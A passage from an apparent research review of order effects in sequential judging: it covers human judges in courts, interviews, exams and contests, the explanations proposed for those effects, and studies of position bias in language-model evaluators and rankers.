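In the asylum and loan data, the quality of the previous case made no further difference once the researchers accounted for the previous verdict. The effect seems to come from having just said yes rather than having just seen a strong case. Chen and colleagues therefore favour the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of similar cases is due to end, but they can't rule out contrast with the previous case because their measures of quality are imperfect.

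### Interviews

In interviews, candidates do worse when the previous candidate was stronger. Radbruch and Schiprowski studied 29,466 interviews for the German study grant and 8,423 at a consulting company, where each evaluator usually saw three candidates in a day. They measured each candidate's quality by the independent ratings of two other evaluators. In the grant interviews, a one-standard-deviation increase in the previous candidate's quality hurt the next candidate about 25% as much as a one-standard-deviation decrease in their own quality. At the consulting company, it hurt them about 45% as much.

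Candidates who followed someone with a yes vote were about 15% less likely to get a yes vote themselves in the grant interviews, and 40% less likely at the company. These are relative changes, unlike the percentage points in the asylum study. About 37% of the grant interviews ended in a yes, so a 15% reduction is between five and six percentage points. Candidates were also about 20% less likely to get the grant or job itself if the previous candidate had received a yes vote in one of two interviews.

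Shuffling could produce a false gap of 9 points in a fixed group of twelve candidates and 50 points in a group of three. But it couldn't explain why the previous candidate mattered so much more than the other candidates.

Radbruch and Schiprowski also tested several other explanations. Neither organisation limited the number of yes votes, so evaluators had no official quota to fill. Evaluators might also still be learning how high to set the bar, and raise it when they meet someone impressive. As this explanation predicts, the previous candidate's influence shrank as an evaluator saw more people. But evaluators who had interviewed in earlier rounds were affected just as much, although they should have had less to learn.

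A candidate's strength in one area mainly lowered the next candidate's mark in the same area. The gambler's fallacy doesn't easily explain this, because an evaluator who expects a weaker candidate after a strong one should tend to mark the next person down on everything. A direct comparison between the two people explains it more easily. Radbruch and Schiprowski conclude that contrast fits best, but accept that more complicated versions of the other explanations could account for some of the results.

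### Essays and examinations

The best evidence for assimilation comes from a Chinese university entrance examination in 2011. Zhao and colleagues analysed 146,727 marks out of 20 that 88 trained markers gave to 67,500 short English essays, which a computer distributed at random. If all of a marker's previous nine marks were 16 or higher, the next essay got 1.8 points more than if none were, after controlling for the student's other English marks. Such long runs were rare. A more common difference, four high marks of the previous nine rather than one, raised the next mark by about 0.6 points, or 13% of a standard deviation.

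The effect varied greatly between markers, and seven of the 88 showed no clear effect. It was weaker in markers who had worked on more examinations and stronger in those whose marks more often disagreed with a colleague's. Shuffling can't explain these results, because it makes neighbouring marks differ more, but changes in a marker's standards could explain some of them. A marker who is generous on Tuesday morning will give several high marks close together even if no essay affects the mark for the next. The analysis allowed only for markers who were generous or strict throughout.

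Earlier experiments with essays found contrast. Zhao and colleagues describe one in which college students gave the same mediocre essays higher marks after poor essays than after good ones. Most of these experiments used untrained markers who scored only a few essays. Attali studied professional markers in a large standardised test and found assimilation, which was weaker when more time passed between marks.

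The same people can show either effect if an experimenter changes what they pay attention to. *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments* (Haar, 2004) reports three experiments in which participants played a teacher and graded two students, the first of whom did either well or badly. Before grading, participants did a seemingly unrelated task that made them focus on similarities or on differences. Focusing on similarities made assimilation more likely, while focusing on differences made contrast more likely. Assimilation was stronger overall.

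### Where each effect appears

| Setting | How the order arose | Effect of a good predecessor, or of a yes just before |
|---|---|---|
| Gymnastics, 2004 Olympics | Related to ability | Higher mark (correlation 0.31) |
| Gymnastics finals, 2009–2017 | Random | None found |
| Synchronised diving | Random, but one draw per event | Possibly a lower mark |
| Asylum decisions | Random assignment to judges | Grant 0.5 to 3.3 points less likely |
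| Loan decisions, flat pay | Random | Approval 8 to 23 points less likely |
| Baseball | Not random, but location measured | Strike 1.5 points less likely |
| Interviews | Close to random | Yes vote 15% or 40% less likely |
| Professional essay marking | Random | Higher mark (up to 1.8 points out of 20) |

All three studies of yes-or-no decisions found that a yes makes a yes on the next decision less likely. Marks on a scale are harder to predict, because a good predecessor lowered them in interviews, raised them in essay marking and left them unchanged in the gymnastics finals. Speed doesn't explain the difference, since umpires decide faster than essay markers yet show the opposite effect. Strict rules don't always prevent an effect either. Gymnastics judges, who follow a detailed list of deductions, show none, but umpires show one even though their rule is more exact.

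The previous case affects close calls most, as with pitches near the edge of the strike zone. More experienced asylum judges showed less contrast and more experienced essay markers showed less assimilation, but experienced interviewers were no less affected than new ones.

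## Why human judges are swayed, and what each explanation predicts

In the women's gymnastics finals, later gymnasts had an advantage but scores showed no influence from the previous gymnast, so the two kinds of order effect probably have different causes. Researchers have suggested that judges hold back extreme marks until they know the field, give extra weight to whatever is new in the latest candidate, remember the first and last candidates best, expect good and bad candidates to alternate, or get tired. Some of these explanations depend on things that only people do, so they may be right about human judges without predicting anything about an AI judge.

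### Holding back extreme marks

Judges have to work out which performances deserve which marks before they can use a marking scale. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, call this process calibration and argue that judges avoid the top and bottom marks until they have finished it. If a professor fails the first student of the day and the second does far worse, both get an F. Giving the first student a C would have left room for a lower mark. Early marks therefore bunch in the middle, which hurts good candidates who go early and helps bad ones.

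Two sets of German data fit this idea. In the television programme *Come Dine With Me*, five people each host a dinner on a different weekday, and over 210 weeks Monday's host won much less often than the others. In 1,836 football matches, referees gave far fewer yellow cards (warnings for serious fouls) in the first 15 minutes than later. But players may commit fewer bad fouls early in a match, so experiments provide stronger evidence.

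In one experiment, German referees watched ten fouls that experts had chosen because about half deserved a yellow card. Referees who saw the fouls as a series, in match order, gave a card for 36.4% of them. Those who judged each foul on its own, in random order, gave a card for 47.3%. So it matters whether referees treat the fouls as a series, but this experiment can't show whether they were reacting to earlier fouls or holding back cards because more fouls were to come.

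*Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments* (2012) separates the two possibilities. Forty-one judges marked the same gymnastics performance as bad, average or good. Of the 21 who expected to mark only that performance, 12 (57%) called it good or bad, compared with 5 (25%) of the 20 who expected to mark eight. Nobody had seen an earlier performance, so only the expectation of later ones could have made the difference. With so few judges, the size of the effect is uncertain.

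Unkelbach and Memmert also describe experiments in which people graded six videotaped oral exams. Good exams got an A 11.5% of the time when they came fifth, but never when they came first. Poor exams got an F 30.6% of the time when they came fifth and 22.4% when they came first. Professors who conduct such exams showed the same pattern as students, although only 16 professors took part. Experience may not help much because, although experts know the scale better, they may also worry more about being inconsistent.

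If judges are cautious because they don't know the field, showing them its limits should help. An older theory of how people use rating scales describes where a performance falls between the worst and the best:

**position in the range = (performance − worst) / (best − worst)**

A judge who already knows how good and bad the performances can get can place even the first one on the scale. Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2015) tested this in *A theory-based intervention to prevent calibration effects in serial sport performance evaluations*. They had 57 handball coaches mark 20 videos of children at a talent trial. Some coaches first watched the two best and two worst performances from an earlier trial. Coaches without this preview gave the best or worst possible mark 7 times in 280 during the first ten videos and 17 times in 280 during the last ten. Coaches with the preview did so 26 and 23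 times.

The preview seems to have removed the early caution, but the result depends on very few extreme marks. When the researchers also counted the second-best and second-worst marks, the early caution disappeared in one of the two skills tests even without a preview.

Another theory, decision by sampling, predicts mild early marks without assuming that judges want to be consistent. It holds that a referee judges a foul by ranking it against other fouls that come to mind. At kick-off, those fouls come from the referee's whole career and include some terrible ones, so a bad foul seems moderate. Later, the referee compares an equally bad foul with others from the same match, and it seems worse. But this theory doesn't explain why judges who expected eight gymnasts were more cautious about the first than judges who expected only one.

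The coaches who saw the preview are the closest human parallel to a listwise evaluator, which has the whole list available before it writes its first verdict. If early caution comes from not knowing the field, the evaluator should show none. It could still give cautious early marks if it had learned the habit from human marking in its training data.

### How a careful judge can produce an order effect

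Early marks can be mild even if the judge isn't trying to be consistent. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) considers a judge who marks candidates one at a time, cannot change a mark later, and wants each mark to be as close as possible to the candidate's final standing. A candidate's standing is their rank from the bottom divided by n + 1, where n is the number of candidates, so three candidates would stand at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The paper measures closeness by squared error, so the best mark is the average of the standings still possible.

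Suppose the order is random, the judge has seen t candidates, and the latest one ranks r-th from the bottom among them. Each of the n − t candidates still to come is equally likely to fall into any of t + 1 gaps: below the worst so far, between two neighbours, or above the best. On average, each gap will receive (n − t)/(t + 1) of them. The latest candidate has r gaps below it, so:

**expected final rank = r + r × (n − t) / (t + 1) = r × (n + 1) / (t + 1)**

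Dividing by n + 1 turns this rank into a mark:

**mark = r / (t + 1)**

Because n has dropped out, the judge doesn't need to know how many candidates are coming. The first candidate always gets 1/2, since the judge has nobody to compare it with. The second gets 1/3 or 2/3, and the third gets 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4.

In a random order, the t-th candidate is equally likely to hold any of the t ranks so far, so the average mark is 1/2 at every position. But later marks are more spread out, which affects who wins. The table shows all six orders of three candidates, where 3 is the best and 1 is the worst.

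| Order of candidates | First mark | Second mark | Third mark | Winning place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | Third |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | Second |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/4 | Third |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | Second |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | First and third tie |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | First |

If the tie is split evenly, the candidate who goes first wins 1/4 of contests, the second 1/3 and the third 5/12. The best candidate can lose only when it goes first, the worst goes second and the middle one goes last. With five candidates, the first wins about 6% of contests and the last about 29%.

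The candidate who goes last also finishes bottom most often, because the marks are symmetrical around 1/2. Going late therefore helps a candidate who needs to win, but is risky for one who only needs to avoid finishing bottom.

This judge has reasoned correctly at every step, so an order effect doesn't prove that a judge is irrational. Wang and Pananjady also prove that the problem affects every formula that bases marks only on a candidate's place in the running order and its rank so far, and always gives a higher rank a higher mark. With four or more candidates, some running order will always put two of them the wrong way round. A judge could avoid this by remembering every earlier mark and fitting each new one between its neighbours, but a scale with few steps would soon run out of room.

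People behave roughly as the formula predicts. Wang and Pananjady showed 240 online workers five circles, one at a time, and asked how large each was compared with the whole set. The two smallest circles got lower ratings the later they appeared, and the largest got higher ones, but the change was smaller. Under the formula, the first circle's rating should not depend on its size, but larger circles got higher ratings even when shown first, possibly because the workers had seen shapes in the instructions and knew how big their screens were.

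The researchers treat such knowledge as extra candidates that the judge saw before the event. If a judge has already seen nine comparable candidates, the first mark can be anywhere from 1/11 to 10/11 instead of always 1/2. The more candidates a judge has seen, the smaller the order effect should be, provided the earlier candidates were like the current ones. A judge who is used to stronger candidates will mark the new ones too low.

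In another experiment, workers rated ten circles. Those who began with the five smallest gave the five largest an average of 8.99 out of 10. Others saw the five largest circles twice and gave them an average of 6.78 the second time. The workers were comparing the circles with what they had already seen rather than using a fixed scale.

The formula fits *Come Dine With Me*, where Monday's host rarely won. It does not explain why later singers in New Wave ranked better on average, or why average marks rose over the first eight positions in the Japanese piano competition, because the formula gives the same average at every position in the running order. Cautious early marking can lower the average only if most contestants deserve high marks, because avoiding extremes then mainly means marking people down.

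It also doesn't explain why the previous candidate has a special influence. If an earlier candidate weaker than the current one is replaced by a stronger one, the current candidate's mark falls by 1/(t + 1), where t is the current candidate's position, no matter how recently the earlier candidate appeared. That is a third of the scale for the second candidate and an eleventh for the tenth. This could explain why earlier interviewees mattered less as evaluators in the German study-grant interviews saw more people, but not why the latest one mattered so much more than the others.

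An AI judge would be in the same position if it had to mark candidates one at a time in a conversation. But its training might serve the same purpose as having already seen many candidates. If so, the order effect should be small for familiar material, such as job applications, and larger for unusual material.

### Extra weight on what is new

Judges may also give later candidates an advantage because of how they compare them with earlier ones. In 1977, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that when people compare two things, the features of the one they focus on count for more. Bruine de Bruin and Keren (2003), in *Order effects in sequentially judged options due to the direction of comparison*, applied this idea to options that people judge one after another. In a contest, judges focus on the current performer and ask themselves, as Bruine de Bruin put it in an interview with Marris (2005)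 in *Compete last, finish first*, "did the last one have this neat new thing?" The current performer's distinctive features therefore count for more than the previous performer's.

Suppose two pianists are equally accurate, so their accuracy cancels out, and each has one special strength worth 2 points. The first has a beautiful tone, and the second has a thrilling sense of rhythm. If judges give full weight to the second pianist's strength and half weight to the first's, the second pianist leads by a point. If each instead has a special fault worth −2 points, weighted the same way, the second pianist trails by a point. So it is better to play late in a strong field and early in a weak one.

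This could explain the late advantage in elite contests, where the performers' distinctive features are mostly good. The behavioural scientist Dan Ariely told Marris that scores may well fall over the sequence in settings where faults stand out more. The larger penalty for going first in the advanced classes of the Japanese piano competition fits this explanation, but it would also fit the calibration explanation if the advanced pianists deserved higher marks.

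Experiments with pairs provide laboratory evidence for the mechanism. In *Reasons for the Referent*, Hodges asked students to rate two candidates for student government or two courses. Some pairs shared good features and had different bad ones, while others shared bad features and had different good ones. Earlier studies had found that the second option's unique features had too much influence on people's preferences. This effect shrank when the students first had to list reasons for how they felt about the options. Their reasons suggested that they were now considering the unique features of both.

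Calibration effects should end once a judge knows the scale, but comparison effects should continue because there is always a previous candidate to compare with. Fasold and colleagues suggest, based on earlier experiments, that calibration takes nine or ten judgments. In the Japanese competition, the penalty for going early was no longer significant from the ninth pianist on, which fits calibration better. The *Great British Bake Off* results don't fit the comparison explanation either. If the judges were mainly noticing faults in the amateurs' baking, later dishes should have done steadily worse, but order made no difference after the first dish.

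The causal mask creates a similar imbalance in an AI judge, because the model's internal representation of the second candidate can include a comparison with the first, but not the reverse. The second candidate's distinctive features still may not count for more, since the final answer draws on both texts. If they do, the advantage of appearing later should become a disadvantage when all the candidates are weak, and asking the model to list each candidate's strengths and faults before choosing should reduce the order effect.

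### Remembering the first and last

People often recall the beginning and end of a series better than the middle. If jurors also prefer the performances they recall best, going first or last should be an advantage, especially when jurors give all their marks after the final performance. But better recall does not always mean a higher mark, since a juror may remember a performance because it went badly.

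Hoffmann and Hosch, in *Predicting serial position effects and judgment errors in retrospective evaluations*, tested the link between memory and judgment in three experiments. Order affected what people recalled and had a similar but less consistent effect on their overall judgments. Participants judged a series as a whole, which is different from choosing the best item in it.

Memory can't be the main reason for the late advantage in contests. *Save the last dance for me* found a similar advantage in Eurovision before 1975, when judges gave all their marks at the end, and afterwards, when they marked each song right after hearing it, which should have put much less strain on memory. A memory effect also doesn't fit the results of the Japanese piano competition, where those who played first did worst and those who played last had no extra advantage.

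People can also rate candidates in the wrong order while remembering them correctly. Wang and Pananjady showed 50 workers five circles, beginning with the smallest and ending with the second smallest. The formula r/(t + 1), where r is a circle's rank from the smallest among the t circles seen so far, gives the first circle 1/2 and the last only 1/3, even though the last is larger. Afterwards, 25 workers correctly recalled that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had rated the two in the wrong order.

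Bruine de Bruin suggests that judges form an impression of each performance as they see it, even when they announce their marks at the end. Unkelbach and Memmert report preliminary evidence that marking everyone at the end removes judges' caution in marking early performances, but they accept that a cautious first impression may last, because people usually adjust such impressions too little. If later performers still have an advantage when judges mark everyone at the end, that is therefore only weak evidence against calibration.

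Early applications stay in a language model's context, but attention may give them too little weight. If the middle of the list gets the least weight, the model could favour the first and last candidates, just as a person with a fading memory might. Marking each candidate immediately may not fix this, because the later marks still come after a long stretch of text.

### Expecting the next candidate to be different

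Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy as the explanation for the verdicts they studied. The fallacy comes from a tendency to expect a short run to look like the whole population. People often believe, for example, that five coin tosses are more likely to give heads, tails, heads, tails, heads than four heads followed by a tail, although the two are equally likely. A judge who makes this mistake will expect a weaker case after a strong one. That expectation can change the verdict in a close case but will rarely do so in an obvious one.

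A judge affected by the gambler's fallacy expects the next case to be weaker before seeing it, whereas contrast arises only when the judge has seen both cases and compares them. Both can produce the same verdicts, which are usually all that researchers see.

Some details favour the gambler's fallacy. The effect on loan officers was stronger after two identical decisions in a row, which fits the idea that a longer run makes a change seem more overdue. It was also weaker when officers spent longer on the current application, perhaps because the evidence then mattered more than their expectation of a change. The main objection is that the German interviewers seemed to compare candidates area by area, which looks more like a contrast effect.

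Judges might also alternate their verdicts to look fair to supervisors who believe in the gambler's fallacy. But this can't explain the loan experiment, because the officers' pay depended only on their decisions and nobody reported the order of those decisions to an outsider.

A judge may also have a private quota, such as feeling that only a few people a day should get top marks. Chen and colleagues describe a study of business school interviews by Simonsohn and Gino, which tested whether interviewers react to the average score they have already given that day. In the asylum courts, the order of recent verdicts was evidence against such a quota.

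None of this applies to an AI judge that outputs a single ranking or choice, because it has no earlier verdict to react to. If a judge writes its verdicts one by one, each verdict could make the same verdict less likely or more likely for the next candidate, because its training data contain both the belief that luck must change and long runs of the same answer. A prompt that asks for exactly three winners out of twelve also creates a real quota, because the judge must reject the remaining candidates once it has accepted three.

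With a language model, researchers can test the effect of the previous verdict separately from the effect of the previous candidate. They can change the previous verdict from "accept" to "reject", leave every application as it was, and ask for the next verdict again. If the next verdict changes, the model is reacting to the earlier one. They can also keep the previous verdict and replace the previous application with a stronger one, which tests for contrast between the candidates.

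### Getting tired

Researchers have often blamed fatigue for order effects in courts and workplaces. Plonsky, Chen and colleagues, in *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects*, point out that order also affects decisions when fatigue is unlikely. They suggest that people who make many similar decisions may be trying to be consistent, or at least look consistent.

Fatigue doesn't explain the music results well either. The Japanese judges were harshest on the first few pianists, when they should have been freshest. Fatigue also doesn't clearly predict the direction of the effect, because a tired judge might become stricter, more generous or less careful.

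An AI judge can't get tired, because it applies the same fixed parameters to the first application and the hundredth. It may still become less accurate as a prompt gets longer. A pause wouldn't help with that, but splitting the list into shorter prompts might.

### What to expect from an AI judge

Candidates whose work is fixed text can't try harder after hearing their rivals, so going late might help them less than it helps live performers, even if the AI judge behaved exactly like a human juror.

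The calibration explanation predicts that a model will avoid extreme marks for early candidates only when it sees the candidates one at a time. Researchers can test this by giving the same model the same candidates one at a time and then all at once. If the early marks are equally moderate in both cases, the model's not having seen the later candidates isn't the cause.

The table shows how an AI judge would behave if each explanation applied to it. Calibration and the formula r/(t + 1) share a column because they make nearly the same predictions. The table omits fatigue because a model can't get tired.

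| What to look for | Calibration, or marking by r/(t + 1) | Extra weight on what is new | Memory for first and last | Gambler's fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late advantage | For strong candidates; weak ones do worse late | In a strong field | For the last candidate, but also for the first | None |
| Milder early marks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Contrast with the predecessor | No more than with other earlier candidates | Yes, but weak | No | Yes, with the previous verdict |
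| Unusual first verdict | Close to the middle of the scale | Low in a strong field, high in a weak one | High | No earlier verdict to react to |
| Dependence on the field's quality | Each candidate's standing in the field matters | Late advantage reverses in a weak field | None | Strongest when many cases are close |
| Persistence when judging waits until the end | No, unless early impressions last | Yes | Yes, and probably stronger | Only if verdicts still come one by one |

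## Which places in the list AI evaluators favour

Different language models favour different places in a list. Some favour candidates at the front, some those at the end, and others those at both ends, in the middle, or in a stretch just after the beginning. The size of the effect also varies. At one extreme there is almost no effect, and at the other a model took four-fifths of its picks from the first fifth of the list.

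For some years the best-known pattern was a U shape. According to Du and Liu, *Lost in the Middle* (2023) gave models several long documents and found that they often overlooked the ones in the middle. That study tested whether models could find information, which is a different task from comparing candidates fairly.

Du and Liu found a similar curve when models did compare candidates. They put one suitable résumé among 14 random ones and moved it through all 15 places. GLM-4-Plus, a large commercial model, ranked the suitable résumé higher near either end of the list than in the middle. ChatGLM3-6B, a much smaller model with no extra training for the task, did best when the suitable résumé came first. Its performance got much worse as the résumé moved back and recovered slightly when the résumé came last.

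### One film in 25 places

The most detailed curve comes from film recommendations. In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to rank 25 films for a user whose recent viewing was in the prompt. They took one film that the user had not gone on to rate and tried it in every place in the list, keeping the other 24 the same. The film ranked best when it was in the early-middle part of the list, and worse when it came first or near the end. Its average rank differed by 3.09 places between the best and worst positions. In a version of the model built so that order could not matter, the difference was 0.06.

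Ranks from 1 to 25 have a standard deviation of about 7.2, so 3.09 places is about 0.43 standard deviations. That is between the late advantage in women's gymnastics finals (0.31) and the one in the New Wave song contest (0.6). But the human figures compare going last with going first, and here both positions were disadvantages.

In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) used the same film ratings and almost the same model as the first study but found a different pattern. They gave the standard version of Llama-3.2-3B lists of 15, 25 and 50 films to rank, without training it for the task. The model placed films near the front of the list in its top five less often than films further back.

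The difference may come from the extra training, or from the choice of films, since Zhang and colleagues followed only unsuitable ones. The two teams also used different methods to rank the films. Zhang and colleagues scored each film by the probability the model gave its text where it appeared in the list. Because of the causal mask, the first film's score could not depend on the other 24, while the last film's score could depend on all of them. Bito and colleagues used the probabilities the model gave the films' identifiers. If the model produces those probabilities after the whole list, as it would when writing an answer, each film's score can depend on all the others. The first method resembles a juror who marks each performance as soon as it ends, and the second a juror who marks them all at the end. Neither team tested whether the choice of method changes which places do best.

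### An even spread can hide inconsistent rankings

An evaluator can favour no place in the list on average and still give a different ranking every time the order of the candidates changes. For example, an evaluator that ranked candidates at random would do this.

Bito and colleagues found a less extreme case. They gave the model each list in 20 random orders and compared its rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For lists of 25 films, tau was 0.64 without any correction, so two rankings agreed on about 82% of pairs. The researchers then tried a correction that estimates which places the model tends to pick and adjusts for them. This evened out the chances of reaching the top five across places in the list, but tau fell to 0.12, or agreement on only 56% of pairs.

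The correction also made the recommendations slightly more useful, with at least one suitable film reaching the top five in 59% of lists, up from 56%. Someone who checked only the accuracy of the top five and the average for each place would have concluded that the correction worked.

The averages can also be flat across places because opposite effects cancel out. If going late helps strong candidates as much as it hurts weak ones, the average for each place will show neither effect. A test of an AI evaluator therefore has to compare individual candidates' results in different orders, as well as the average for each place.

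### Long lists and the front

In long lists, options near the front can have a very large advantage. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the correct answer from lists of 5 to 160 options. They spread the correct answers evenly over the list, but as the list grew, the models' picks moved towards the front. In a medical task with 160 options, Qwen3-30B made 46% of its picks from the first fifth of the list, Phi-4-mini made 69% and Llama-3.1-8B made 81%. An even spread would have put 20% there.

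The number of options affected accuracy more than the amount of text did. Phi-4-mini's accuracy in the medical task fell from 85% with 5 options to 9% with 160. Adding irrelevant text without changing the options lowered its accuracy by at most 5.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 35%.

Lin and colleagues also identified the wrong option that a model rated highest, then inserted the correct answer at different points in the list. The later it appeared, the more often the model stayed with the wrong option. Some of the stronger models recovered slightly when the correct answer came last, but not enough to reverse the trend.

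Roy and colleagues found the opposite with four résumés, where the strongest did best when it was listed last. List length alone can't explain the difference, because Bito and colleagues' model still favoured later films in lists of 50.

Long lists also make answers less stable. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten decision models, which choose from a list of options without writing any text. They divided the share of questions a model answered correctly in every order they tried by its average accuracy. For OpenAI's Decisions API, this ratio was 97.8% when it sorted user requests into 4 categories and 44.2% when it sorted them into 151. Part of the fall comes from the test itself, because the researchers tried as many orders as there were options. With 151 categories, the model had to answer each question correctly 151 times instead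 of four.

### Scores that stop distinguishing good from bad

A candidate's place in the list can also affect how well the evaluator distinguishes it from the others. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (Korikov, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on scoring text passages from 0 to 3 for how well each one answered a search query. The models received a batch of passages in one prompt and listed their scores in the same order.

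When the batch contained 90 passages in random order, the models gave relevant and irrelevant passages near the end almost the same scores. In batches of 30, they distinguished the two fairly well throughout. A late place in the large batch therefore reduced the influence of quality on the score, rather than only raising or lowering scores by a fixed amount.

Human judges who are still learning the scale distinguish candidates better later on, whereas the three models became less accurate at the end of the list. The calibration explanation predicted that an evaluator with the whole list available would show no early caution, and the models showed none. Their loss of accuracy at the end must have a cause other than calibration.

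Korikov and colleagues also compared the scores passages received in a batch with the scores they received one at a time. Claude 3 Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro gave much lower scores in a batch, except at the very front. GPT-4o's batch scores were close to its one-at-a-time scores, but slightly higher at both ends. Splitting a list into smaller batches could create a new problem, since scores sometimes jumped at the start of each batch. With batches of 30, the 31st passage could outscore an equally good 30th passage because it came first in its batch.

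The models did far worse when the researchers shuffled the passages and asked for a ranking instead of scores. They often gave the same answer for different shuffles, such as ranking the third passage first, the twelfth second and the thirteenth third, regardless of what those passages contained. But in the films study, rankings from different orders agreed on most pairs, so this reliance on position may have been specific to the prompt or the task.

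### Is it the place or the label?

A preference for the first candidate may be a preference for the label "A". Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose among three job applicants, presented in all six orders. The order made a large difference, but the labels always ran from "A" to "C", so either the place or the label could have caused this.

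Du and Liu separated the effect of position from the effect of the labels by shuffling the labels. They had trained one model to choose among résumés without any protection against order effects. With the labels in alphabetical order, the model did very well when the suitable résumé came first. When the labels were shuffled, it did worse with the suitable résumé in first place than in some other places. Much of the model's apparent preference for first place was therefore a preference for the label "A".

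Shuffling the labels didn't remove the position effect. The model's accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1) still differed by 0.208 between its best and worst places. The difference was 0.014 for a version that the researchers redesigned to reduce order effects.

Labels and places also interacted. The model did best with "A" in first place, "D" in fourth and "G" in seventh, which are their places in the alphabet. A full test therefore has to try each label in each place, because subtracting an average bonus for "A" and an average bonus for first place doesn't correct for the interaction.

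In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the models favoured options because of their place in the list rather than their numbers. When the researchers numbered the options backwards, so that the highest numbers came first, the models still favoured the front of the list.

### Good options and poor options

If judges give extra weight to the latest candidate's distinctive features, appearing late should help good candidates and hurt poor ones. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found the opposite in language models.

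In one study, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B chose between two résumés, or between two paint colours for a child's room. The options came in four levels of quality, and the two in each pair were about equally good. All three models favoured the first option when both were from the best level and the second when both were from the worst. The preference switched at different levels for different models. For résumés, Llama 3 8B favoured the first option in the top two levels, while the other two models did so only in the top level.

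The theory about distinctive features could still be right if the models focus on the first option instead of the latest one. The first option's strengths would then count for more in a good pair, and its faults in a poor one. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares each option with a standard learned in training and exaggerates the difference. They accept that this doesn't easily explain their results with three options, where the middle one sometimes did best. At the least random setting, GPT-4o-mini chose the middle colour every time at the second-lowest quality level. Llama 3 8B, however, never chose the middle colour at the second-highest level, and chose the first and last equally often.

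These effects are probably larger than in an ordinary list, because the researchers used small, older models and chose pairs in which the model did not consistently prefer either option. At the least random setting, GPT-4o-mini chose the résumé in its favoured place in about 94% of comparisons, but it would probably do so much less often if one applicant were clearly better.

### Breaking ties or changing the winner

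Picking the first of two equally good candidates is a harmless tiebreak. *Utility Engineering* (2025) treats order effects as a way for language models to express indifference when they have to choose. Yin and colleagues show that order can also override a real preference.

In their example, a model values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. With no randomness, the first option always wins, A by 5.2 to 5.1 and B by 5.3 to 5, so the model looks indifferent. If the first option's value also varies at random by up to 0.4 in either direction, with every amount equally likely, A wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and B wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first. Over both orders, B wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the model's preference for B.

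The researchers could run this test because language models have a temperature setting that controls how random their answers are. At the lowest temperature, the models chose the same place at least 98% of the time for every pair of colours. At a higher temperature, 8 of the 12 combinations of model and quality level showed a significant preference for one colour. In those cases, the order had been making the model choose, at the lowest temperature, the colour it chose less often at the higher one.

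When order overrode a preference, the preference was usually small. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also finds that, in choices between two options, position effects occur mostly when the options are close in value. Human judges, such as baseball umpires, show the same pattern. But any judge with a small bias will show it most in close decisions, so we can learn little about the cause from this similarity.

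### The order of the scoring instructions

Even when each candidate has a separate prompt, the scoring rubric lists its descriptions of what each score means in some order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) changed that order while keeping the descriptions for scores 1 to 5 the same.

GPT-OSS-20B tended to choose whichever score came first in the rubric, while Gemma-3-27B tended to choose the last. When Gemma-3-27B marked summaries of news articles, it chose the last score on the list 31% of the time and the first 12% of the time, even though every score appeared in every place equally often.

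Rubric order can change which candidate wins even though each candidate is scored in a separate prompt. The researchers ranked four responses to each question twice, once using the average score over ten rubric orders and once using ten repeats of the usual order. The top response differed on 15% to 41% of questions, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of these changes may come from ties. Repeating the usual order mostly gives the same whole-number score, so two responses can easily tie at 4, whereas averaging over different orders can give 3.9 and 4.1. This could help explain why the winner often changed even with GPT-OSS-120B, which showed almost no preference for any place in the rubric.

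A prompt may also ask for several scores at once, such as one for fluency and one for accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that the order of these criteria affected the scores. In the most extreme case, Qwen3.5-9B's average score for one criterion changed by 0.80 points out of 5 depending on where that criterion appeared in the list.

### Newer models

Order effects among candidates have become small in some newer models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports how often judges changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. On a set of difficult comparisons, Claude Haiku changed its verdict on 29.3% of pairs and GPT-5.6 without reasoning on 9.7%, but judges that reasoned before answering changed theirs on only 1.4% to 2.6%. This fits the earlier evidence that models that write out their reasoning are less limited by the causal mask.

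Reasoning doesn't always remove order effects. When Lin and colleagues told models to think step by step, accuracy improved, but the models still favoured the front of long lists. More reasoning also didn't remove the rubric effect in the GPT-OSS models.

Order also affects some recent models when they answer immediately. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) had four models choose which of two attributes a future update should improve, answering with only a letter. Order hardly affected GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemma4-31B. Among pairs with a clear winner, Claude-Sonnet-5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed the winner nearly half the time when the two attributes swapped places. The questions had no correct answer, so many of the choices may have been close.

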